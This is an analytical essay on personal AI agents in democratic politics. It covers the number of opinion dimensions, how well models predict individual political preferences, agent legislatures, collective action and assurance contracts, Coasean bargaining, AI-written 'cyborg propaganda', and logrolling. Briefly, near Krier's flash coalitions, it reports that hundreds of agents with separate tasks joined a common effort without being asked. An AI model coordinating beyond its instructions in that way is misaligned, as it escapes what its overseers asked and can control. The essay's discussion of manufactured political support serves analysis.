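Parties reduce the number of dimensions by bundling issues. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, points out that bundles spare voters the effort of judging every proposal but aren't guaranteed to suit everyone. Residents can answer the town's five questions in 32 combinations, and the two parties offer only two of those combinations. A resident who picks the closer party agrees with it on an average of 3.4 of the five questions.

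Scarce attention has a similar effect. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, says that most people are too busy to follow local politics. A small, fairly extreme minority willing to spend the time can therefore capture a school board or a primary election. Questions that interest nobody in that minority stay off the agenda.

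Many opinions may also be too weak to fight over. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit together. Many people's answers also changed from one interview to the next, apparently at random, and Converse suspected that these people had no real opinion. Christopher Achen (1975) and Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008) replied that measurement error causes part of this instability.

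Newer data support the reply. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, analysed a survey that asked Americans about subjects such as climate policy and taxes, and asked most of them again ten days later. Those asked twice switched sides in only 8.1% of cases, and people with weaker party loyalties were no less consistent. Some may have remembered their earlier answers, but the result suggests that the public holds real and varied opinions. If so, agents could act on many preferences that parties now ignore.

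### Counting dimensions

One way to count dimensions starts with the correlation between every two issues, which is 0 if opinions on them are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. The eigenvalues of the table of correlations show how much of the variation in opinion lies along each independent line of disagreement. They always add up to the number of issues. If the eigenvalues are λ₁ to λₙ, the number of dimensions is

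D = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

With five issues, the results look like this:

| Correlation between every two issues | Eigenvalues | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | about 1.2 |

In the middle row, for example, the eigenvalues sum to 5 and their squares sum to 10, so D = 5²/10 = 2.5. If every pair of *n* issues has the same correlation *r*, the formula reduces to D = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). For the earlier votes on a property tax and a Sunday trading ban, it gives about 1.2 dimensions in the reinforcing society and 2.0 in the cross-cutting one.

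Random answers inflate this measure. Suppose opinions on five issues have a true correlation of 0.9, but half of the variation in people's answers is random. The correlation between the answers is then only 0.45, and the measure gives 2.8 dimensions instead of 1.2. People with no opinions, answering at random, would score five, the maximum. Researchers therefore need to question the same people at least twice to check that the extra dimensions are real.

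### The case for agents

An agent can follow every issue, so it doesn't need a party to summarize them. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes that each citizen's agent vote on every bill according to its owner's preferences, which would mean nobody had to accept a party's bundle of positions.

Hall's proposal is broader and more cautious. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) discussed in March, he wants AI to help people understand politics, to represent them faithfully, and to operate under rules that AI companies cannot change at will. He imagines that each person would be represented by "a tireless, automated delegate" that could watch council meetings, file comments on regulations, track what elected politicians do and suggest how to vote. It might also make policy alongside human supervisors. Hall hopes that such delegates would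 narrow the gap between people who take part in politics and people who don't, and so bring neglected issues back onto the agenda.

Hall also gives reasons the delegates might fail. His group found that agents' stated political views shifted when they had to do repetitive, thankless work. In another experiment, an AI system reproduced professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its advice. The companies that supply the models can also change an agent's behaviour at any time. Hall regards these as design problems and wants to work on them first in low-stakes settings.

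The best evidence that models can predict political preferences that party bundles miss comes from Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors trained six language models on some of these choices and tested them on others. The models tended to predict individual choices better than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always preferred Bolsonaro's. The volunteers' preferences therefore had structure that the two bundles missed, and the models captured some of it.

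### How partisanship can collapse many issues into one

Even when more issues are recorded, people may come to split along the same lines on many of them. In *Interindividual cooperation mediated by partisanship complicates Madison’s cure for “mischiefs of faction”*, Kawakatsu, Lelkes and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain why American polarization had worsened as the number of issues in national politics grew. Madison's argument suggests that more issues should reduce polarization.

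They simulated 40 people, half in each of two parties, who never change party. Each person cares about a fixed number of the available issues and takes a liberal or conservative position on each of them. A round of the simulation has three steps:

1. Every two people interact once for each issue they both care about, whatever their parties. Either can pay a small cost to give the other a larger benefit. Some people always help and some never do. Others help only those who agree with them on the issue, or only those who disagree.
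2. One person, chosen at random, considers copying someone else, and is more likely to pick a person who has done well. Copying within a party always goes ahead. Copying across parties goes ahead with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the strength of party bias.
3. If the copying goes ahead, the learner usually takes over the other person's way of helping, issues and opinions. Occasionally the learner explores instead and takes up a random set of issues. The opinions on these issues follow the party line with probability *p* and are otherwise random.

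Kawakatsu and colleagues ran each version of their simulation 150 times, for 20 million generations a run. Without party bias, the results support Madison. When more issues were available, people helped each other more and members of a party agreed less. Having each person care about fewer issues had an even stronger effect. Helpful people could then gather around issues that free riders had not yet taken up.

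With complete party bias (*p* = 1), members of each party were as similar to each other, and as different from the other party, as possible. If everyone cares about the same three issues, for example, everyone in one party is liberal on all three and everyone in the other is conservative on them. The correlations between the issues are all 1, so the three issues have become one dimension. If people care about only some of the issues, party bias also leads members of a party towards caring about the same ones, unless people explore a great deal.

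Part of this result follows from the assumptions, since everyone starts with their party's opinions and complete party bias prevents them from adopting any others. The results for weaker bias are more informative and fairly encouraging. Unless people explored very often, most of the division disappeared when *p* fell from 1 to 0.75. At that level, about one in five successful acts of copying still crosses party lines, so opinions keep spreading between the parties.

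Partial party bias had little effect on how much people helped each other. Complete bias increased cooperation substantially, but only when people rarely explored. In such a society, people benefit individually from a division that harms them collectively, so they have little reason to end it. With moderate exploration, people cooperated about as much without party bias as with it, so the bias increased polarization with little gain in cooperation.

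The model shows that adding issues need not add lasting dimensions to politics, because people who learn only from their own party can come to hold its whole set of opinions. This is one possible explanation for the growing alignment of American opinions that DellaPosta found. However, the model has only 40 people and a handful of issues, and it doesn't include elections, laws or vote trading.

### Choosing partners by past agreement

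In the simulation, party bias affects whose opinions people copy, but not whom they meet. Agents might instead prefer to work with the agents of people who had agreed with their principals before. That preference would affect whom the agents met, but not whose opinions their principals copied. The principals' opinions could then still vary along five dimensions while the agents' coalitions divided along only one or two.

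How much these agents would gain from the habit depends on how many dimensions there already are. If opinions on each issue split evenly, two people who agree on one issue will agree on another with probability (1 + r²)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the issues. With five dimensions, the probability is 50%, so past agreement doesn't predict agreement on a new issue. With 1.2 dimensions, it is about 90%. With 2.5 dimensions, it is 62.5%, which is high enough for an agent to adopt the habit, but an agent that dealt only with past allies would overlook 37.5% of the people who share its principal's view on the new question.

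Under perfect coordination, an agent could ask everyone about the new question, so it would not need such a shortcut. Agents that coordinate less well might keep to old allies because they trust them more. But a record of kept promises would be a better reason for trust than a record of agreement, and opponents on an issue can also have kept their promises.

The closer parallel to partisan copying is an agent that doesn't know what its principal thinks about a question and assumes she agrees with other members of her party. It then attributes opinions to her that she hasn't adopted.

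### How well models know one person's politics

The most encouraging results come from agents with a lot of information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, since revised with the model Claude Opus 5.5, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, and a model then predicted their answers to General Social Survey questions it had not seen, on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

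| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile predicted people's answers hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic predictions and people's own consistency. They also reduced the model's tendency to place all of a person's attitudes along one line, but more than a third of that distortion remained.

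Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report much weaker results. They built digital twins, models meant to imitate particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.20, and lower still on political outcomes. The twins were no more accurate than models given only the person's demographics, and their answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much.

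The two studies measured different things and gave the models different information. Most of the 500 questions concerned personality, reasoning and economic choices, so they probably gave the twins less information about political attitudes than Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

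The kind of error agents make about people's preferences matters as much as its size, because making people look too consistent reduces the number of political dimensions. Bang and colleagues found this error when they gave models only demographic profiles, including party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. If five issues had a correlation of 0.15 among real people, they would have 4.6 effective dimensions. Multiplying that correlation by 4.6, the top of the range for correlations, would reduce them to 1.7. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar exaggeration in attitudes to gender roles, where political views explain about 10% of the variation among real people but 60–69% in the models.

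Such errors could create a false majority. Parties can turn the cross-cutting society into the reinforcing one by persuading two-fifths of voters to adopt the party line on Sunday trading. If agents mistakenly recorded the same two-fifths as already following the party line and voted on those records, they would create the reinforcing society's 55% majority for both measures, although no voter had changed her mind.

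A personal agent should know more about its principal than her demographics, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a well-informed agent. But they show what an agent may fall back on when it lacks information about her. Making the answers more random does not solve this. Bang and colleagues found that with one model, the usual methods of adding variety made simulated people switch sides about twice as often as real people. Their own method makes the simulated public more realistic by giving each simulated person lasting departures from the party line. But it assigns these departures at random, so it can match the variety of a whole electorate while misrepresenting every person in it.

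### Agents that voted for their students

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Hall's class at Stanford tested AI agents as voters. Students voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later explained their political principles to an agent however they liked. The agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Party bundles are a tougher comparison. Suppose two parties gave opposite answers to all ten questions, and a student's views on the questions were unrelated to each other. The closer party would agree with her on 62% of the questions on average, so the agents did no better than a simple two-party system could have. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models may do better. Two agents matched all ten of their students' votes. One of these students had asked for the hardest possible questions, and the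 other had told his agent to argue with him.

The class then put the agents into a legislature with three proposals to decide. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy votes with, and the software enforced every deal. Agents often paid others that already planned to vote the same way. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, but Hall and his colleagues could not tell whether this was strategy or luck. Hardly any agent knew what its student would give up to win something more important. An agent without this knowledge could record many dimensions of its principal's views and still bargain badly over them.

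Interviews can also shape the views they are supposed to record. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they built where agents interview people and then deliberate for them. In a discussion about banning social media for children under 15, a parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. She has at least two concerns, and an agent that asks about only one will miss a dimension of her opinion. People can correct their agents on Habermolt, but persuading them to come back proved difficult. Low and Duys warn that uncorrected agents will make people's voices more alike, because many agents run on the same model.

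Principals may also mislead their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses people who strategically choose which preferences to reveal to the AI that represents them. A resident who expects a compromise over noise might claim to want complete silence, so even an accurate record of her statements could misrepresent her preferences.

### From recorded to contested dimensions

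Suppose the agents in the town record all five dimensions of opinion without error. Organized political conflict would still have only one dimension if the residents, like the tenant choosing a governor, could only pick one of two bundles. Separate votes on each question would let them contest all five. Agents would make frequent separate votes much easier, but somebody would still have to put the questions on the ballot. Contesting more dimensions would not necessarily bring calm, since majority rule often has no stable outcome when voters disagree on several dimensions at once.

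Detailed knowledge of preferences could even reduce the number of contested dimensions. Suppose the noise comes from one bar, and 40 residents live close enough to hear it. Their agents could settle on a closing time with the owner's agent in an afternoon, perhaps in return for a small payment. The disagreement would appear in the agents' records but never reach the council. The agents might settle the bus lane dispute the same way, leaving the council to fight over the tax, the school and Sunday trading.

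## When organizing becomes cheap: collective action by agents

The 40 neighbours of a noisy bar might settle with its owner even without agents, since they are few and each loses sleep. People seldom manage this when a harm affects thousands of them only slightly. Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to get something they all want unless someone forces them to or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. Agents would make it much easier for such a group to organize, but they would not necessarily give its members a reason to contribute.

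### Why large groups stay silent

Suppose cleaner air would be worth $50 to each of 10,000 residents, and a campaign for it needs donations. A resident who gives $20 hardly changes the campaign's chances, and she will breathe the same air whether she gives or not. So she keeps her $20, and everyone else does the same. Olson called such a group latent, and he called a group privileged if at least one member would gain enough to pay the whole cost alone. For example, a company that expects to earn $300,000 from a new permit will hire a lawyer to get it, whoever else might benefit. Groups of a few firms fall in between. Each firm notices whether the others contribute, and they may or may not cooperate.

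Olson argues that larger groups have more difficulty acting together, for several reasons. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to pay for the benefit on everyone's behalf. The group also has to spend more on organizing, which includes communicating with members, bargaining over who pays what, and hiring staff.

Olson used this to explain why particular industries win tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. Many trade associations are small. In the American metal products industry, 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. He did not think business as a whole had the same advantage, because all companies together are also a large group. They had failed to stop progressive taxation or new welfare laws.

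Large groups that organize often attract members by offering something other than their political aims. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew quickly while government-paid advisers gave its members priority. Its membership then fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though it was winning popular laws for farmers. Olson argues that membership fell because farmers outside the organization could now get the advice more easily. If agents give everyone good advice, today's unions and professional associations might likewise lose the members who joined for the services.

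Size can also help a group organize. The sociologist Pamela Oliver notes that women and African Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than paraplegics or Armenian Americans. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. If one resident in 5,000 cares enough about clean air to spend $1,000 on it, a town of 10,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one of them, compared with 2% for a street of 100. That person could pay the full cost of organizing the town if it were $1,000, but could do little if it were $600,000.

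### Organizing costs and free-riding

A factory plans an expansion that would be worth $300,000 to its owner and cost each of the 10,000 residents $50. The residents would lose $500,000 in total, so the expansion would do more harm than good. If they have a right to refuse it, they only need to find one another and say no. Organizing would cost $600,000 at $60 each, so they would do better to put up with the expansion, but at 10 cents each it would cost $1,000 and be worth doing.

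Now suppose the factory has a right to expand, and its owner will give up the plan for $320,000. This would cost each resident $32, which is a good bargain. But a resident whose neighbours pay will get the clean air for nothing. Economists call this free-riding, and a loyal agent would do it for any principal who did not think it wrong. Even if agents could coordinate perfectly and bind their principals to any deal, a principal might still do best by not signing one.

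In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) distinguishes free-riding from a lack of assurance that others will contribute. He imagines people deciding whether to help build a dike before a flood. Someone who expects his neighbours to build it may free-ride, staying at home because the dike will protect him anyway. Someone who expects them to stay at home will do so too, because a half-built dike is useless. This lack of assurance could stop even people who would never free-ride.

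An assurance contract addresses the lack of assurance by taking effect only if enough people sign. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus that the organizer pays to each signer if too few people sign. Suppose a contract to buy off the factory asks each signer for $40 and needs 8,000 signatures. The table shows how much one resident gains or loses compared with letting the expansion go ahead.

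| Other residents who sign | She refuses | She pays unconditionally | She signs an assurance contract | She signs one with a $5 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7,999 | $0 | −$40 | $0 | +$5 |
| Exactly 7,999 | $0 | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| 8,000 or more | +$50 | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

The condition protects her from wasting $40, and the bonus gives her a reason to sign even if she expects the contract to fail. But if 8,000 others sign, she is still $40 better off refusing. Tabarrok solves this by requiring everyone's signature, so that the last row cannot occur. With the bonus, signing is then better for her whatever she expects the others to do. Everyone signs, and the organizer never has to pay the bonus. Without the bonus, everyone might still sign, but it might also happen that nobody does, because a resident who expects others to refuse gains nothing by signing.

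Olson had already considered conditional pledges and rejected them. He argued that people will leave the signing to others if a contract does not need every signature, and that any member can hold out for a bribe if it does. The dominant contract avoids the bribery problem only if the organizer can credibly refuse to bargain with holdouts. A unanimity requirement can also easily fail. If 10,000 agents each sign independently with 99.9% probability, all of them will sign about once in 22,000 attempts.

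Tabarrok's simplest version also assumes that the organizer knows what the good is worth to each person. He goes on to analyse a case in which people know only their own values. The most that an organizer can expect to collect, after paying any bonuses but before paying for the good itself, is then

v × K × (the probability that exactly K people sign),

where K is the number of signatures required and v is the lowest value at which people choose to sign. The probability matters because only when exactly K people sign does each signature decide the outcome, which leaves no room for free-riding. Suppose the residents' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The best contract then needs about 5,000 signatures, and residents sign if clean air is worth at least $50 to them. The chance that exactly 5,000 of the 10,000 sign is 0.8%, so the organizer can expect to collect only about $2,000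 for something worth $500,000 to the town.

Dominant assurance contracts are more likely to succeed when people place a similar value on the public good being funded. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where the values of 100 people cluster closely around the average, the contract succeeds more than 99% of the time. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* doubts that such contracts can usually raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value something above a given amount. It suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting how much people value things. Personal agents would have this information but also a reason to hide it. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals" about public goods.

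Tabarrok reports there that the bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that an earlier experiment by Cason and Zubrickas also found that the bonuses increased the supply of public goods. These results are encouraging, but a laboratory cannot reproduce a town of 10,000 people whose agents have months to look for a way out of paying.

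Voters can avoid all these difficulties by passing a law. A majority of 5,001 could tax every resident $32 to pay off the factory, and nobody could free-ride. Once organizing takes little effort, agents will therefore often find it easier to form a majority than to collect voluntary contributions.

### The same power in the hands of a majority

A majority can use this power against its neighbours as easily as against a factory. Suppose 6,000 of the same residents vote to take $80 from each of the other 4,000. This raises $320,000. Collecting the money costs $20,000, and the remaining $300,000 gives each member of the majority $50.

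| | Residents refuse the expansion | A majority taxes the minority |
|---|---|---|
| People who organize | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Gain to each, before organizing costs | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of organizing at $60 a head | $600,000 | $360,000 |
| Cost of organizing at 10 cents a head | $1,000 | $600 |
| Net effect on everyone, at 10 cents a head | +$199,000 | −$20,600 |

At $60 a head neither group organizes, and at 10 cents both do. The cost that kept the factory's victims from organizing had also restrained the majority, as Madison hoped it would. No other cost would let one group organize without the other, because organizing is worthwhile for both at anything below $50 a head. If the town wants to allow the refusal and prevent the tax, it needs a rule about what majorities may do.

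Free-riding makes matters worse for the minority. The majority can limit the payments to people who joined the coalition before the vote, which gives every member a reason to join. Tabarrok finds that contracts work much more easily when the organizer can exclude people who don't sign. But all 4,000 people in the minority benefit if the tax fails, including those who did nothing to stop it. They could defeat it by paying 1,000 members of the majority $51 each to change sides, or $12.75 for each of the 4,000, but each would rather let the others pay. Easier organizing could therefore help a majority that is dividing up money more than the people who have to pay.

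A requirement to treat everyone in the same circumstances alike would take away part of this advantage, because the majority could no longer reserve the payments for its own members. The 4,000 would still have to solve their own free-rider problem. An assurance contract might solve it if they trusted its terms.

### Krier's bargaining society

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed optimistic account. Krier wrote it in a personal capacity while working on policy at Google DeepMind. It starts from Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Because it is neither, governments impose general rules, which treat a trivial nuisance and an intolerable one alike. Krier thinks agents could make these private settlements practical for millions of people.

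In one of Krier's examples, which is close to the factory case, the agents of 10,000 residents learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions, form a coalition in a nanosecond, and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. If the residents in the earlier example asked for their full $500,000, the factory would drop its plan. Krier calls these single-purpose alliances "flash coalitions" and compares the result to a union that can stand up to concentrated wealth. Nobody has yet observed the agents of thousands of different people combining in this way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents with separate tasks had joined a common effort without being asked, but those agents did not represent different people.

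Krier anticipates that some people will exploit their power to refuse. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, one owner can demand an absurd price. Krier would let the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says the owners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and would not increase the exaggerator's own payment.

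Whether that is true depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the club asks for $30,000 for each of them. The third owner can raise the price by claiming to need $35,000, and will be tempted to if she thinks the developer can afford it. If the developer names a fixed payment that the owners can only accept or refuse, none of them can raise it by exaggerating, but the developer may offer too little. No rule of this kind removes the conflict entirely.

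His other safeguards discourage obstruction. People who repeatedly make inflated claims would lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the value they claim. Agents would also represent people who lose when a project fails, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents, and anyone who vetoed the project would have to compensate them. If 5,000 tenants would each have saved $20, a veto would cost the homeowners $100,000. This makes the homeowners consider the tenants, but it also replaces their right to refuse with an option to refuse for a fee.

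Krier wants only some decisions to depend on willingness to pay. Agents would bargain on that basis over matters such as delivery routes, but would give each person equal weight on community matters such as a neighbourhood's character. He also proposes public support, perhaps through vouchers, so that poor people have capable agents.

Krier acknowledges that bargaining cannot supply the rights people start with, such as a right to make noise or to have quiet. The starting point affects both who ends up rich and what people agree to. For example, a poor farmer may sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. The state must also still enforce contracts and prohibit catastrophic acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. Krier concedes that better coordination could let minorities hold majorities hostage, and he leaves the remedy to future designers.

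Madison feared the opposite, a majority taking from a minority, and the tax on the 4,000 shows that bargaining does little to prevent this. The two sides could save the $20,000 cost of collection if each member of the minority paid the majority $77.50 directly. Each member of the majority would then get about $51.67 instead of $50. Both sides would prefer this to the tax, so it counts as a successful bargain, but the minority would still lose almost everything that the majority meant to take. If the 4,000 instead started with a right not to be singled out, the 6,000 would have to buy their consent and would make no profit.

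Krier acknowledges a related problem that he attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu. People with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it tomorrow, because nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. The 6,000 could accept the money this year and tax the minority anyway next year. Krier answers that public records of every offer and automated auditing would discourage such abuses. These measures might deter an official from taking a bribe, but they are less likely to deter a majority that isn't ashamed of taxing the minority.

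### When everyone can object to everything

Economists who study agents in markets are more cautious than Krier. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. Agents can carry on many negotiations at once, for months, because they use computing power rather than people's time. However, using them can waste effort overall even when it saves effort for each person.

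Their example of this congestion is the job market. When AI makes writing a tailored application almost effortless, people apply for far more jobs. Employers have to read more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. A careful letter also no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job.

The same could happen to a town council. If the agents of 10,000 residents each send one objection a week, and an official needs a minute to read each one, reading them all would take 167 hours a week. The council would probably have its own AI system summarize them. But 10,000 letters used to prove that many people cared enough to write. Letters written by agents don't prove this, and summarizing them doesn't help. Victims of a diffuse harm would have more trouble getting attention, even though it would be easier for them to object.

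Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to bring back some of the lost barriers, for example by charging for each post. A council could charge for objections too, but a fee high enough to discourage idle complaints from the rich would also stop some poor residents from raising serious ones. Giving each resident 20 free objections a year would be fairer, because people would have to choose what matters most to them regardless of their income.

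Any such allowance requires the council to know that each objection comes from a different person. Otherwise, one operator could invent thousands of residents, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues discuss ways to prove that someone is a unique human, including a system that scans irises. They also point out that agents could make better procedures practical. For example, some methods of matching people with jobs need each person to rank a huge number of options, which is too tedious for most people but easy for an agent that knows their tastes. By the same reasoning, a council could ask agents to rank dozens of possible budgets and learn what people want without waiting for them to organize.

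### Drafting a text that a majority will accept

People who share an aim still have to agree on wording, and this part of organizing gets harder as a group grows. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, modelled an AI mediator that drafts the text. In their simulations, each agent has an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. A language model turns these sentences into a common position in repeated steps:

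1. Every agent begins in a coalition of its own.
2. The mediator picks two coalitions that are close to each other, writes ten sentences combining their positions, and proposes the one closest to the average, giving the larger coalition more weight.
3. Members vote on the proposal. In the basic version, an agent approves if the new sentence is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. Those who approve usually form a new coalition around it, though in some versions enough of their old coalition must agree first.
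4. The process stops as soon as one coalition contains a majority.

The best mediator needed 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one sentence per round and 41.8 when it proposed random sentences. Some runs with strict coalition rules never produced a majority. These figures are weak evidence about real negotiations, because the model also wrote the agents' opinions, and the similarity between two sentences stood in for approval. The mediator also knew every agent's true position, and Briman and colleagues leave the case where agents lie about their preferences to future work.

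The stopping rule matters more for Madison's problem. In Briman and colleagues' example with three agents, A, B and C, the mediator finds a compromise between B and C. Those two are a majority, so the process ends without consulting A. A happens to benefit, because it is 4 units from the compromise and 9 from the status quo, but the process would have ended the same way if the compromise had been ruinous for A. A mediator like this could help the 6,000 agree on a tax as easily as it could help the factory's victims agree on a demand. Briman and colleagues list majority dominance among the problems for later versions to address. A simple change would be to continue until the coalition includes, say, 80% of the agents, although this would also let a fifth of the town block a good plan.

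### Lobbies and manufactured support

Concentrated interests will have agents too. They gain less from easier organizing because they were already organized, but agents will let them reach people they could not reach before. Suppose the residents decide by majority vote whether to allow the factory's expansion. The owner could offer $51 to each of 5,001 residents, who would each gain a dollar after accounting for the harm. This would cost $255,051 and leave the owner with almost $45,000. The other 4,999 residents would lose $50 each, and the harmful project would go ahead. They could try to buy back a few votes, but they would first have to overcome their own free-rider problem. If the expansion needed unanimous consent, the owner would have to pay at least $500,000 and would give up.

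AI could also weaken some established lobbies. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* discusses Olson's later argument that stable countries gradually fill with small groups that defend their privileges. Its example is German tax advisers, who profit from complicated tax law and would have less money for lobbying if AI could fill in everyone's tax return. The article predicts that they would fight back, for instance by demanding that a certified professional approve every AI-prepared return. Personal agents would threaten many similar businesses, so restrictions on what agents may do could be among the first laws those businesses lobby for.

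An organized interest may not need to win people over if it can make them appear to agree. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, called cyborg propaganda. A campaign's central office sends thousands of volunteers an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. An AI system writes each volunteer a different message, in a style that suits their background and earlier posts. The volunteers approve the messages with a couple of taps and publish them under their own names. Readers see what looks like thousands of people independently reaching the same opinion.

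Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on a platform called LogiVote, which writes unique comments for supporters to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Proving that each account belongs to a real person would not expose such a campaign, because real supporters post the comments and only the source of the message is hidden.

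Kunst and colleagues take the case in favour seriously. Ordinary people have little influence alone, and they could gain some by pooling their voices, much as workers do in a union. People who struggle to write persuasively could express views they really hold, and dissidents under a repressive government could all speak at the same moment, so that nobody has to go first. For this to count as real empowerment, in their view, four conditions must hold:

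- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can find out who wrote the instruction, who paid for it and why.
- They can change the messages substantially before posting them.
- The organizer is identifiable and has to follow the same disclosure rules as other political campaigners.

They argue that the commercial systems fail on every count. However, their paper is a conceptual analysis, and they accept that nobody has shown how much these campaigns change people's minds.

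Loyal personal agents would meet some of these conditions better, since they start from what their principals want and could refuse instructions from an unknown source. But to officials, a flash coalition of worried residents would look much like a campaign run by the factory, because each would produce thousands of differently worded messages within minutes. Officials who had been fooled a few times might start to ignore both, which would hurt the residents more, since the factory could still send its lawyer.

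Kunst and colleagues want governments to require the companies that coordinate such campaigns to register as political organizations and disclose who is behind them. This is feasible because the companies sell their products openly and leave financial records. The rule would be harder to apply to 10,000 agents that found one another without a central office, agreed on a demand and disbanded the same afternoon.

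## Logrolling across issues and the majority cycles it produces

The factory's neighbours were fighting over a single question. People who disagree about several questions can also logroll, which means trading support on one for support on another. A councillor might vote for a colleague's swimming pool, which she considers a waste of money, because he will vote for her library. Agreeing to build a smaller pool would instead be a compromise on one issue, and paying her for her vote would be vote buying. Logrolling benefits the traders only if they care about the issues to different degrees.

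In *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), Miller uses "logrolling" only for deals among a majority, which can impose its package on everyone else. He uses "vote trading" for deals among a few people whose votes happen to decide the result. The two are easy to confuse because in a committee of three, any two members who make a deal are also a majority.

### How a trade can defeat two majorities

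In the cross-cutting society, 35% of voters want both the property tax and the ban on Sunday trading, 25% want only the tax, 25% want only the ban, and 15% want neither. Both measures pass if people vote on them separately.

Suppose that voters who want only the tax care more about stopping the ban than about getting the tax, and that voters who want only the ban care more about stopping the tax. Each group is winning on the measure it wants but losing on the one it cares about more, so it would rather have neither measure than both. Their agents therefore propose dropping both. The 15% who want neither join them, and the package wins by 65 to 35, although 60% of voters want each measure that it rejects.

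The victory does not last, because 60% still prefer the tax to no tax. Someone proposes the tax alone, and it passes. Someone else then proposes adding the ban, which also passes, and the society is back where it started.

| Winner | Loser | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | Both measures | 65 to 35 |
| The tax alone | Neither measure | 60 to 40 |
| Both measures | The tax alone | 60 to 40 |

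This is a majority cycle. Whatever the society decides, a majority prefers something else.

Miller shows that if people's views on each question do not depend on how the others turn out, a cycle exists whenever a logroll defeats the package made up of every majority position. Any other package can be turned into that one by replacing its minority positions with majority positions, one at a time. Each replacement wins its vote because only one question is at stake. If a logrolled package defeats the package of majority positions, these replacements lead from the logrolled package back to the one it defeated, completing a cycle.

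In 1957 Anthony Downs called this kind of alliance a coalition of minorities. It succeeds only if more than half of the people either lose both questions or lose one and care more about it than about the one they win.

| Society | Lose both | Lose one | Share of those losing one who must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | 35% | 10% | Not enough even if all join (45%) |
| Cross-cutting | 15% | 50% | More than 70% |
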